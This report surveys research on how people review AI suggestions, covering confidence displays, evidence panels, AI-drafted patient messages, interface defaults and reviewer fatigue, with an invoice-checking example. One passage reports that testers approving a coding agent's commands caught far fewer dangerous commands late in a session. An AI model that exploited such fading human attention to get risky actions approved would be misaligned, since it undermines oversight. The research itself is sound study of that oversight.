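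Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, something else about those questions could account for part of the gap.

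Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them. Business software is well suited to this because it can compare a stated reason with structured records. On the 100-unit invoice, it could mark "10 units were not received" in red beside an unmatched receipt for ten units.

A clerk would probably follow a wrong answer less readily than the participants in this experiment did. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers already seemed plausible, and Theta was far less accurate than a good current model. Accounts staff also know their suppliers better than the participants knew South American population figures.

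### Evidence on the same page

Participants looked at the evidence much more often in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026). Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims with an AI's true-or-false verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents. The documents opened within the page when clicked, so nobody had to visit another website. For each claim, participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

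One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the evidence, a second saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. The AI's verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
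| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be chance. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations did reduce how often people opened all the evidence, from 83% of the time without one to 55–57% with one. People may have felt the explanation told them enough.

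Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues used 36% of the wrong verdicts, while those in the study by Kim and colleagues followed 68–83% of the wrong answers. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so their experiment can't show how much of this difference the evidence made. Some of it may come from the "do more research" option, which is an easier way to reject an AI than committing to the opposite answer. Participants also chose that option for 27% of the verdicts that were right. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people will open a document when it is one click away and the task is about checking, though the documents were short and the participants had only eight claims to assess.

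Evidence can also reassure people who have misread it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a model, in a smaller fact-checking experiment with 16 people per group. All the groups that had help were confident even when they were wrong. Groups that saw passages were more confident than those that saw only explanations, whether their judgments were right or wrong. In the study by Warren and colleagues, some participants judged the evidence by its appearance, trusting documents that contained statistics even though the page didn't name the source. An invoice page should show each record's number, its date and who posted it, so that the clerk doesn't have to guess how reliable the record is.

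### How likely is the suggestion to be wrong?

Good sources make a check cheaper, and a good confidence signal tells the reviewer when a check is worth the trouble. With the €40 mistake, checking a suggestion that has a 1% chance of being wrong is worth €0.40, or 48 seconds of staff time. If the chance is 20%, checking is worth €8, or 16 minutes. (A company can also use confidence to decide which cases reach a reviewer at all.)

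Without a confidence signal, people tend to judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

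The models' explanations gave users less information about which answers were right than the models' probabilities contained. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which researchers can read but users normally don't see. When Steyvers and colleagues compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer, these probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75–78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

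A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 suggestions marked 90%, about 90 should be right. The table compares a calibrated system with an overconfident one, using invented figures.

| Confidence shown | Suggestions | Right if calibrated | Right in an overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
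| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence shown and the share of suggestions that prove right, weighted by the number of suggestions at each confidence level. In the overconfident system, the gaps are 15, 10 and 5 percentage points, so the error is 10 points. A company can calculate this error from its own closed cases and use the same cases to correct the confidence scores, as Bansal and colleagues did when their model's raw confidence proved unreliable.

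Confidence scores have to separate right suggestions from wrong ones as well as be well calibrated. A system that marks every suggestion 85% and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the clerk choose which ones to check. Steyvers and colleagues measured this separation with their pairs.

Even a score that does both describes a group of cases. If the model marks 100 invoices like the 100-unit one at 90% and ten of them have a misfiled receipt, the score is accurate, but the clerk still can't tell which ten. Fok and Weld therefore object to judging reliance by the outcome alone. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and an unsure person is right 60% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when that answer is wrong.

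### Percentages, bands, words and highlights

Software can show the same doubt in several ways.

| Format | On the 100-unit invoice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "90%" | Lets the reviewer compare suggestions finely | Can look more exact than it is |
| Band | "Medium confidence" | Quick to read and easy to link to a rule | Hides differences within a band and exaggerates them at its edges |
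| Words | "Not sure that ten units are missing" | Can state what the doubt is about | People may read "not sure" differently |
| Highlight | "Ten units are missing" marked in yellow | Points to the part that needs checking | Unmarked text may look safe |

In its design guidelines, SAP suggests considering high, medium and low confidence bands instead of exact percentages. It asks how valuable it is for a user to know that a suggestion has a confidence of 99.4% and not 99.3%. The difference is surely useless to a clerk, since 99.4% means six mistakes in every 1,000 suggestions and 99.3% means seven, which is too small a gap to justify checking one suggestion more carefully than the other. A company would have trouble even confirming the difference, because it would need to follow up roughly 100,000 suggestions at each score.

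Confidence bands work best when each one calls for a different action. "High" might mean the reviewer only needs to glance at the records, and "low" that the page shows the evidence without proposing a payment. The company should publish the error rate for each band, because "high confidence" could otherwise mean one mistake in 20 or one in 2,000. Cut-offs between bands also create artificial jumps, as the red triangle seemed to do in the experiment with veterinary radiologists.

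A percentage should be labelled with what it measures. In the study by Warren and colleagues, one claim carried the verdict "False" with 31% certainty, which a clerk could easily misread as meaning that the claim was probably true. The researchers calculated the figure from how evenly the model's probability was split between "true" and "false", so it wasn't a 31% chance that the verdict was right. People did respond to the numbers, using the AI's verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low.

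Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers. People were more confident in an answer when the model expressed more certainty. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a system that always expresses the right amount of doubt. On those responses, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

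But their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Like the people in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, they knew when to be suspicious but lacked the knowledge to do better. A clerk who reads "not sure that ten units are missing" has a better chance of finding the right answer if the page also shows the other receipts.

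Highlighting is most useful in long suggestions, where a single score can't show which sentence is doubtful. Kim and colleagues cite recent studies of highlighting and of doubt expressed in words, and report that some kinds helped people rely on AI appropriately while others didn't. On the invoice, the software should highlight the claim that ten units are missing but not the amount, because the multiplication is certain to be right. But highlighting based on the model's own probabilities might miss that claim if the model was never given the second receipt, because little in its input would suggest the claim is wrong.

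### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs start with an answer and then help the person judge it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed leaving out the answer. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the software helps rule out unlikely options, the person chooses which options to examine and in what order, and the software shows the evidence for and against each one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study from a clinical setting, contrasts this with systems that "recommend and defend", which can push people into accepting the answer without question or rejecting it outright.

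On the 100-unit invoice, the page would compare two explanations of the gap.

| | Ten units never arrived | Ten units came in another delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | This order has receipts for only 90 units | An unmatched receipt shows exactly ten units of the same item |
| Evidence against | The unmatched receipt for ten units | That receipt has a different reference |

Software can also estimate how strongly each fact counts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence:

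weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the explanation is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

A positive weight supports the explanation and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unmatched receipt for the right quantity appears in 80% of cases where the goods came in another delivery and in 4% of cases where they didn't. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. If the odds of another delivery, based on past cases, are 1 to 4, finding the receipt multiplies them by 20, to 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%.

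Le and colleagues tested the approach by asking members of the public to judge from six features whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw only the evidence for and against each of the three price ranges. The third group made more accurate decisions than the others. It overrelied on the AI less than the first group but rejected slightly more of the AI's correct judgments. Participants' written comments suggest that the third group based its decisions more on the evidence and less on background knowledge.

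In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. They were paid £3, plus up to £6 for accurate estimates. Evaluative AI didn't significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged little with the evidence.

The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, while in Kornowicz's version people had to press separate buttons to see the arguments for and against. The buttons may have discouraged people, just as links did in Kim and colleagues' study. The income task also had more than three times as many features and only four cases, so participants had little chance to get used to the method. Neither experiment involved people deciding about their own work.

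The most practical objection is that weighing evidence takes time. Fok and Weld regard evaluative AI as a form of cognitive forcing and warn that it may slow people down, demand more effort and leave them less satisfied. Kornowicz also expected it to be the slowest and most demanding design, although Le and colleagues had found no increase in decision time. If reading both sides takes an accounts clerk an extra minute, that adds €0.50 to the cost of each review. If 5% of suggestions are wrong and each mistake costs €40, the design must help clerks catch at least another quarter of the wrong suggestions to cover the added cost.

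Miller intended evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, which rules out most invoice exceptions. A disputed contract or an unusual supplier claim would fit better. The evidence also has to be complete. If the software fails to find the second receipt, the page will list only reasons to think the ten units never arrived, and the clerk will probably pay €1,800 even though the software didn't recommend it.

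## Do people check drafts and pre-filled values before accepting them?

A clerk checking the €1,800 has one figure to test, but a draft reply may be wrong in any of its statements or leave out something important. The best evidence on how people handle drafts comes from medicine. Patients write to their doctors through an online portal, a language model drafts an answer, and the doctor sees the draft in the inbox next to the patient's message.

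### Four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

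Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians left each error uncorrected, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it without fixing the error. An edit therefore doesn't show that someone checked the part of the draft that mattered.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 75% of the physicians agreed afterwards that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have taken less care than they would in their own practice. Nobody answered the same messages without drafts, so although the typo came from the draft, some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis unaided.

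Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking such a note usually remembers the conversation, but a doctor checking a drafted reply has to work out what a good reply would contain, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save. The clerk with the 100-unit invoice has the same problem, having never seen the deliveries.

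### Drafts in daily use

Clinicians answering real patients often don't use AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covers 75 staff at a New York health system over ten months. Staff could start from the draft, start from a blank reply or use their usual reply screen, and they chose the draft 19.4% of the time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for those written from scratch.

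Staff chose which drafts to use, so some of the gap may exist because they used drafts for easier messages. The 7% also leaves out time spent looking at unused drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. If staff used the draft in a fifth of their replies, 100 drafts led to about four uses and saved roughly a minute and a half in total, which staff would lose by looking at each draft for one second.

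A Dutch hospital had much higher use and no measurable saving. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but in more than half of those cases they then replaced nearly all the text. Only a quarter of all replies kept more than about a tenth of the draft.

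| Median time | Blank reply | Draft, nearly all replaced | Draft, more than a tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up to the totals. Keeping some of the draft shortened the writing by 14 seconds, but clinicians spent 19 seconds longer reading first. The overall difference of four seconds could easily be due to chance. Use varied widely, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although the drafts for every specialty were generated from the same instructions.

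Two earlier American pilots fit this pattern. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) found longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also found no time saved, but clinicians' scores for workload and emotional exhaustion improved. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch.

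These pilots used models from the GPT-4 generation, and drafts have improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages and rated drafts from two models run by the hospital above those from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software. They also expected to edit the hospital models' drafts less. The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness. Clinicians' willingness to send drafts may therefore grow faster than the drafts' safety improves.

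### Where the time savings come from

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared a blank text box with a pre-filled one. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third could change the draft only by giving the model instructions.

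| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the surgeon changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time, all answers | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time, changed drafts only | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time, but correcting a draft took about as long as writing an answer. All the time saved came from the 110 drafts that surgeons left unchanged. By a rough calculation from these averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each, which is enough to read a short paragraph but not to look anything up.

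Leaving the drafts unedited usually produced good answers. Other surgeons in the group, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. So a low rate of editing doesn't prove that people are careless, and forcing them to change more text could make the answers worse.

Harder messages need more editing. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same patients, and counted what a clinician would have to add and delete. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. The two combine into one score:

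expected reduction in editing = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what clinicians' replies usually cover. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say (recall), but their precision was 20%, so the clinician would have to delete four fifths of the text. The score averaged over the messages was 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft scored 24%, so much of the editing reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the model.

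The most worrying gap is in how often replies asked about symptoms. Clinicians did so in 36% of their replies, while models without extra guidance did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes in diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant.

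Dartmouth warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing one, but Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the edits and didn't time anyone. The Indian surgeons took about as long to edit a draft directly as to write their own. The Dutch clinicians who replaced nearly all of a draft had the longest median time, though the difference was small.

### Which errors get through

Clinicians screen out some bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics for errors. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The used drafts had fewer obvious faults, such as a wrong name in the greeting or an incomplete answer to the patient's question.

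A few subtler faults, including failures to send the patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that were used. This fits the idea that clinicians catch obvious errors but miss omissions, though the evidence is weak. A difference of about one percentage point among 132 drafts is only one or two messages, and the model's error labels fully matched a physician's in only half of the 100 messages the physician checked.

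Such errors can be dangerous even when they are rare. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, cite a simulation in which about 7% of drafts to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. In a live trial they also cite, clinicians could ignore drafts and often did, which gave them fewer chances to send a bad one. They sent only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing, far below the rate among Biro's physicians.

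This helps explain why use, speed and correctness don't rise and fall together. A doctor can open a draft and rewrite it, which raises use without saving time. Another can save time by sending drafts unedited, and the replies will be as good or bad as the drafts. If a hospital's drafts improve from 90% to 98% correct, all three measures may rise while its doctors catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

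### What happens if the reviewer does nothing

A default is what happens if a person does nothing, so when a draft fills the reply box, its wording is the default. One of the Indian surgeons would have told patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair. The draft stated one week, and the surgeon left it because it was "not completely wrong". Patients would then get different advice even though no doctor had decided to change it.

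The Dutch hospital avoided this by making clinicians choose between the draft and a blank reply, and by preventing them from sending the draft straight away. Its clinicians changed far more text than the Indian surgeons did. But the choice screen may not be the reason, because the clinicians were answering their own patients on many subjects, while the surgeons were answering standard questions about one operation. Nobody in these studies tried both arrangements on the same messages.

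Direct experiments on AI values in business forms are harder to find than experiments on drafts, but the draft results suggest that an unchanged value is weak evidence that anyone agreed with it. For an amount or an account number, a form should therefore keep the suggestion outside the field until the reviewer chooses it. The form can pre-fill a value that is easy to check and correct, such as the category of an office purchase.

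### When agreeing is easier than disagreeing

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, an opinion piece about student services, points out that a workflow favours approval if approving takes one click and rejecting takes several steps or a written justification. The imbalance matters because a clerk who spends two extra minutes rejecting a suggestion loses that time immediately, but if the clerk accepts it and it causes a €40 mistake, someone else will probably deal with it next month.

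Asking why someone rejected a suggestion can be useful, since the answer may reveal a fault in the model. The software can ask after the decision has taken effect, with a short list of reasons and the option to skip the question, so that a clerk doesn't have to write an explanation before issuing the correct payment.

At Ericsson, even agreeing with an AI tool's prediction took engineers too much work. *Design implications of an AI-assisted error categorization tool in an industrial setting* (Boklund and Stocks, 2026) examines a tool that predicts whether a failed software test points to a fault in the product, the test or the test environment. Engineers were supposed to confirm or correct each prediction, partly so that the company could retrain the tool. To do this, they had to open an edit form, choose a category and save it. On the dashboard, 47% of the tickets had no category.

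Boklund and Stocks added a button next to the tool's prediction that lets engineers confirm it. This saves engineers work mainly when they agree with the prediction. Over three months, the tool's average confidence was 81% but its average accuracy was only 36%, so most predictions needed correcting. Three buttons, one for each category, would make correcting a prediction as quick as confirming it. A tired engineer might still click the predicted category out of habit, so the log from the failed test should be visible.

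### Accepting everything at once

When a user saves an SAP form with suggestions still open, the "Unaccepted Recommendations" dialog lists each field with its suggested value. The user can accept them all, reject them all or continue editing.

The dialog has advantages over a form that adopts suggestions silently. No value enters the record without a click, the user sees every open suggestion in one list, and accepting takes no more clicks than rejecting. Someone entering a routine order with six obvious values can finish in a second.

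If each of the six suggestions has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so roughly one list in four contains a mistake. When one suggestion is wrong, accepting all lets the mistake through, and rejecting all discards five correct values. The right choice is to go back to the form, but that is the slowest option, and the dialog appears just when the user has decided to finish.

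Required fields give users another reason to accept suggestions. SAP's software saves the record only if every required field has a value. The accept and reject buttons look equal, but when a required field contains only a suggestion, accepting fills the field and lets the user save, while rejecting leaves it empty and produces an error message. The list also shows the values without the records behind them, so users can't check the values there.

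A tick box beside each value would solve the first problem. The boxes should start empty, because pre-ticked boxes would be another default. Rejecting a required value could take the user to that field with the other options open, instead of to an error message. Accepting everything at once is best kept for low-risk values that a separate rule has confirmed, such as a postcode that matches the supplier's town.

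### Partial edits and undo

Reviewers do most of their useful work by editing a draft, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians who revise AI-written notes often correct details such as names, doses and test procedures. Software can help by making each of these details easy to change without reopening the whole text.

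Changing one detail may affect others. If a clerk changes the payment on the 100-unit invoice from €1,800 to €2,000, the draft email to the supplier may still contain a request for a €200 credit note. Both the original amount and the request were based on the claim that ten units were missing, so the software should remove the request when the clerk changes the amount, and show that it has done so.

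Reviewers can also tell the model what to change instead of editing the draft themselves, but this takes work too. When the Indian surgeons did this, they gave an average of 2.6 instructions for each draft they changed. The screen marked additions in green and deletions in red, and the surgeons could go back to earlier versions. An invoice page could mark changes to the supplier email in the same way, because an unnoticed change of wording might alter what the company is claiming.

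Undo helps with slips, such as when a clerk clicks the wrong row and notices immediately. It does less to correct overreliance, because people who believe a suggestion have no reason to reverse it. The physicians who missed the ketoacidosis would not have recalled their messages. Undo is more useful if the decision stays open for a while and new information can send it back to the reviewer. For example, if the warehouse links the second receipt at three o'clock, the software can return the invoice to the clerk before the evening payment run.

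### Feedback buttons

Many tools put thumbs up and thumbs down buttons beside each suggestion. In one of the live trials that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians gave fewer thumbs down after engineers revised the model's instructions, but they didn't use the drafts any more often. Fewer thumbs down therefore don't necessarily mean that more drafts are worth sending. People also can't flag errors they don't notice, so they may even give a thumbs up to a wrong draft that reads well.

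A button that names a specific fault, such as "Missed a delivery", gives the developers more to investigate than a thumbs down, and the clerk can choose it in a second. The interface must also distinguish giving feedback from rejecting a suggestion. A clerk who clicks a thumbs down and then saves the form might reasonably assume that the software has discarded the suggestion, when it has only recorded an opinion.

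### Showing how much of the text came from the AI

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, propose a different kind of control, which lets writers use AI text but shows them how much they have taken from it. They first had 47 people do two writing tasks about a short story, one of analysis and one of fiction. People who saw a complete AI answer to the analysis task wrote texts closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment than people who saw no suggestion. For the fiction task, where the AI offered only an outline, the only clear effect was on sentiment. Because the tasks differed as well as the suggestions, the weaker effect may not be due to the outline.

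One reflective writing interface is an editor with a side panel. The writer pastes in any AI text they consulted, and bars in the panel rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less similar to it. Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in some text, another tried to lower the bars, and a third concluded from the panel that they could rely on the AI more.

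Four students are too few to show whether the bars change how people write, and Welzel and Vincent didn't measure whether the writing was correct. Similarity is the wrong thing to display for a reply to a supplier, because a clerk could reword a false claim such as "ten units did not arrive" until the bar fell to zero, and it would still be false. A more useful panel would list the factual claims in the email and mark those that no record supports, whether the clerk or the AI wrote them.

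### Controls for the 100-unit invoice

The clerk can see both receipts and has answered the question about the missing units. The remaining step is to make each decision take about the same effort, so in this proposal each one needs a choice, one supporting detail and a confirmation.

| Decision | Supporting detail | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,800 | Mark the second receipt as belonging to another order | Prepares a credit note request for the clerk to review |
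| Pay €2,000 | Link the second receipt to this order | Removes the credit note request |
| Pay another amount | Enter the amount and pick a reason from a list | Removes the parts of the draft email that no longer fit |
| Hold the invoice | Pick the person to ask | Sends the question and brings the invoice back with the answer |

To accept the suggestion, the clerk has to deal with the receipt that contradicts it. A clerk in a hurry could still mark that receipt wrongly, but could no longer pay €1,800 without looking at the receipt. A clerk who rejects the suggestion doesn't have to write a reason, because linking the receipt already explains the decision. Developers can also learn from that click that the model missed a delivery, so the page doesn't need a thumbs-down button.

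Even when every option takes the same number of clicks, agreeing with the figure on the screen takes less thought than finding another. To avoid adding to that difference, the page gives all four buttons the same size and colour, preselects none of them, and doesn't let the Enter key trigger any. The invoice can't be approved in bulk while the second receipt remains unmatched.

The clerk can reverse any payment decision until the evening run. The email to the supplier has its own send button but isn't sent until the run, so a clerk who changes their mind before then doesn't have to withdraw a claim the supplier has already read.

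## How many suggestions can one person review well?

The controls on the 100-unit invoice depend on the clerk paying attention. The clerk will probably read the first exception of the morning carefully, but by the eightieth may have accepted dozens of correct suggestions in a row and started to read the receipts less closely. A longer queue can therefore lower the catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects or corrects.

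### Rare errors are easy to miss

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that established the effect. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

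This could happen because people become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer "absent" (a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from their surroundings didn't reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not reliably do better than novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

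The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, a clerk who sees a long run of correct suggestions learns to expect no errors.

It is partly sensible for reviewers to be less suspicious when errors are rare. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, an odd-looking quantity probably has an innocent explanation. But this habit becomes harmful when a missed error is far worse than a needless check. The percentages for X-rays also may not carry over to invoices, because a clerk can add up quantities instead of judging an image.

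Attention can also fall within a single session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can prompt users to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The two figures come from different testers, and those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start.

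According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven simple remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms.

### The burden of verification

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, gives several reasons why checking is tiring. People can usually tell when a reply they are writing is finished, but when they check one, they don't know whether it contains an error, what the error would look like or when to stop searching. If they find an error, they have to correct it and check again. A search that finds nothing feels like wasted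 time, so people may gradually check less when the software is usually right.

The reviewer remains responsible for the result. Feigh traces this problem to David Woods, who pointed out in 1985 that automation can in practice make decisions for which a person is still held responsible. On this view, a company that holds clerks accountable for AI-assisted payments should also give them the time and authority to check those payments.

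How much checking is enough? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error grows with time but each extra minute adds less. The best checking time is then

checking time = k × ln (error rate / threshold), where threshold = k / (c − r)

Here k is the average time to find an error that is there, c is the time lost to an error that gets through, and r is the time needed to repair one that the reviewer finds, all in minutes. Below the threshold, checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, c is 600 and r is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

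A reviewer who follows this rule spends about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. Improving the model shortens review but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error until the model's error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors easier to find, as the second receipt does on the invoice page, lowers the threshold and lets fewer errors through.

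Reviewers who trust the model too much can appear more productive. If 10% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes that 1% are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the company loses about 33 minutes overall once it has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

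The rule assumes that reviewers decide how hard to look. The search experiments suggest that some of the decline happens without a decision. If so, telling clerks the true error rate would help only partly.

### Reviewing everything or only the doubtful cases

In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 suggestions and 30 are wrong. Clerks could spend one minute on each suggestion and catch 60% of the errors. Or they could spend three minutes on each of the 200 suggestions with the lowest confidence, catch 85% of the errors among them, and accept the other 800 unread. As before, a minute of staff time costs €0.50 and a missed error costs €40.

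| | All 1,000, one minute each | Least certain 200, if they contain 21 errors | Least certain 200, if they contain 12 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 16.7 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Errors caught | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Errors left | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Cost of time and missed errors | €980 | About €790 | About €1,090 |

If the smaller group contains 21 errors, selective review saves almost seven hours and lets through about as many errors as full review. If it contains only 12, selective review lets through eight more errors, which cost more than the saved time is worth. The better choice therefore depends on how reliably the model assigns low confidence to its errors.

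Concentrating the errors may also help the reviewers. In the full set, 3% of suggestions are wrong, but if the 200 contain 21 errors, the rate is 10.5%, so clerks see errors often enough to keep expecting them. They could still miss many, since people in an experiment described below missed half of the targets when targets appeared at a rate of 10%.

### How well does confidence rank errors?

Researchers measure ranking with a statistic called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues applied the same idea to their pairs of right and wrong answers. The table converts AUROC into errors in the example, assuming the scores of right and wrong suggestions form bell curves of equal width.

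| AUROC | Errors among the least certain 200 | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 25 |
| 74% | 15 | 17 |
| 85% | 21 | 12 |
| 90% | 24 | 9 |

The ranking needs an AUROC of about 85% to match full review on errors, but only about 74% to match it on cost, because the savings on review time offset a few extra €40 mistakes. The AUROC needed to match full review on cost gets closer to 85% as mistakes become more expensive.

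A model's stated confidence often falls short of that. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models read values from invoices and order forms and rate their confidence. The AUROC of these ratings was between 55% and 74%. Measuring how often a model gave the same answer across five attempts was no better, because a model that misreads a figure tends to misread it the same way each time.

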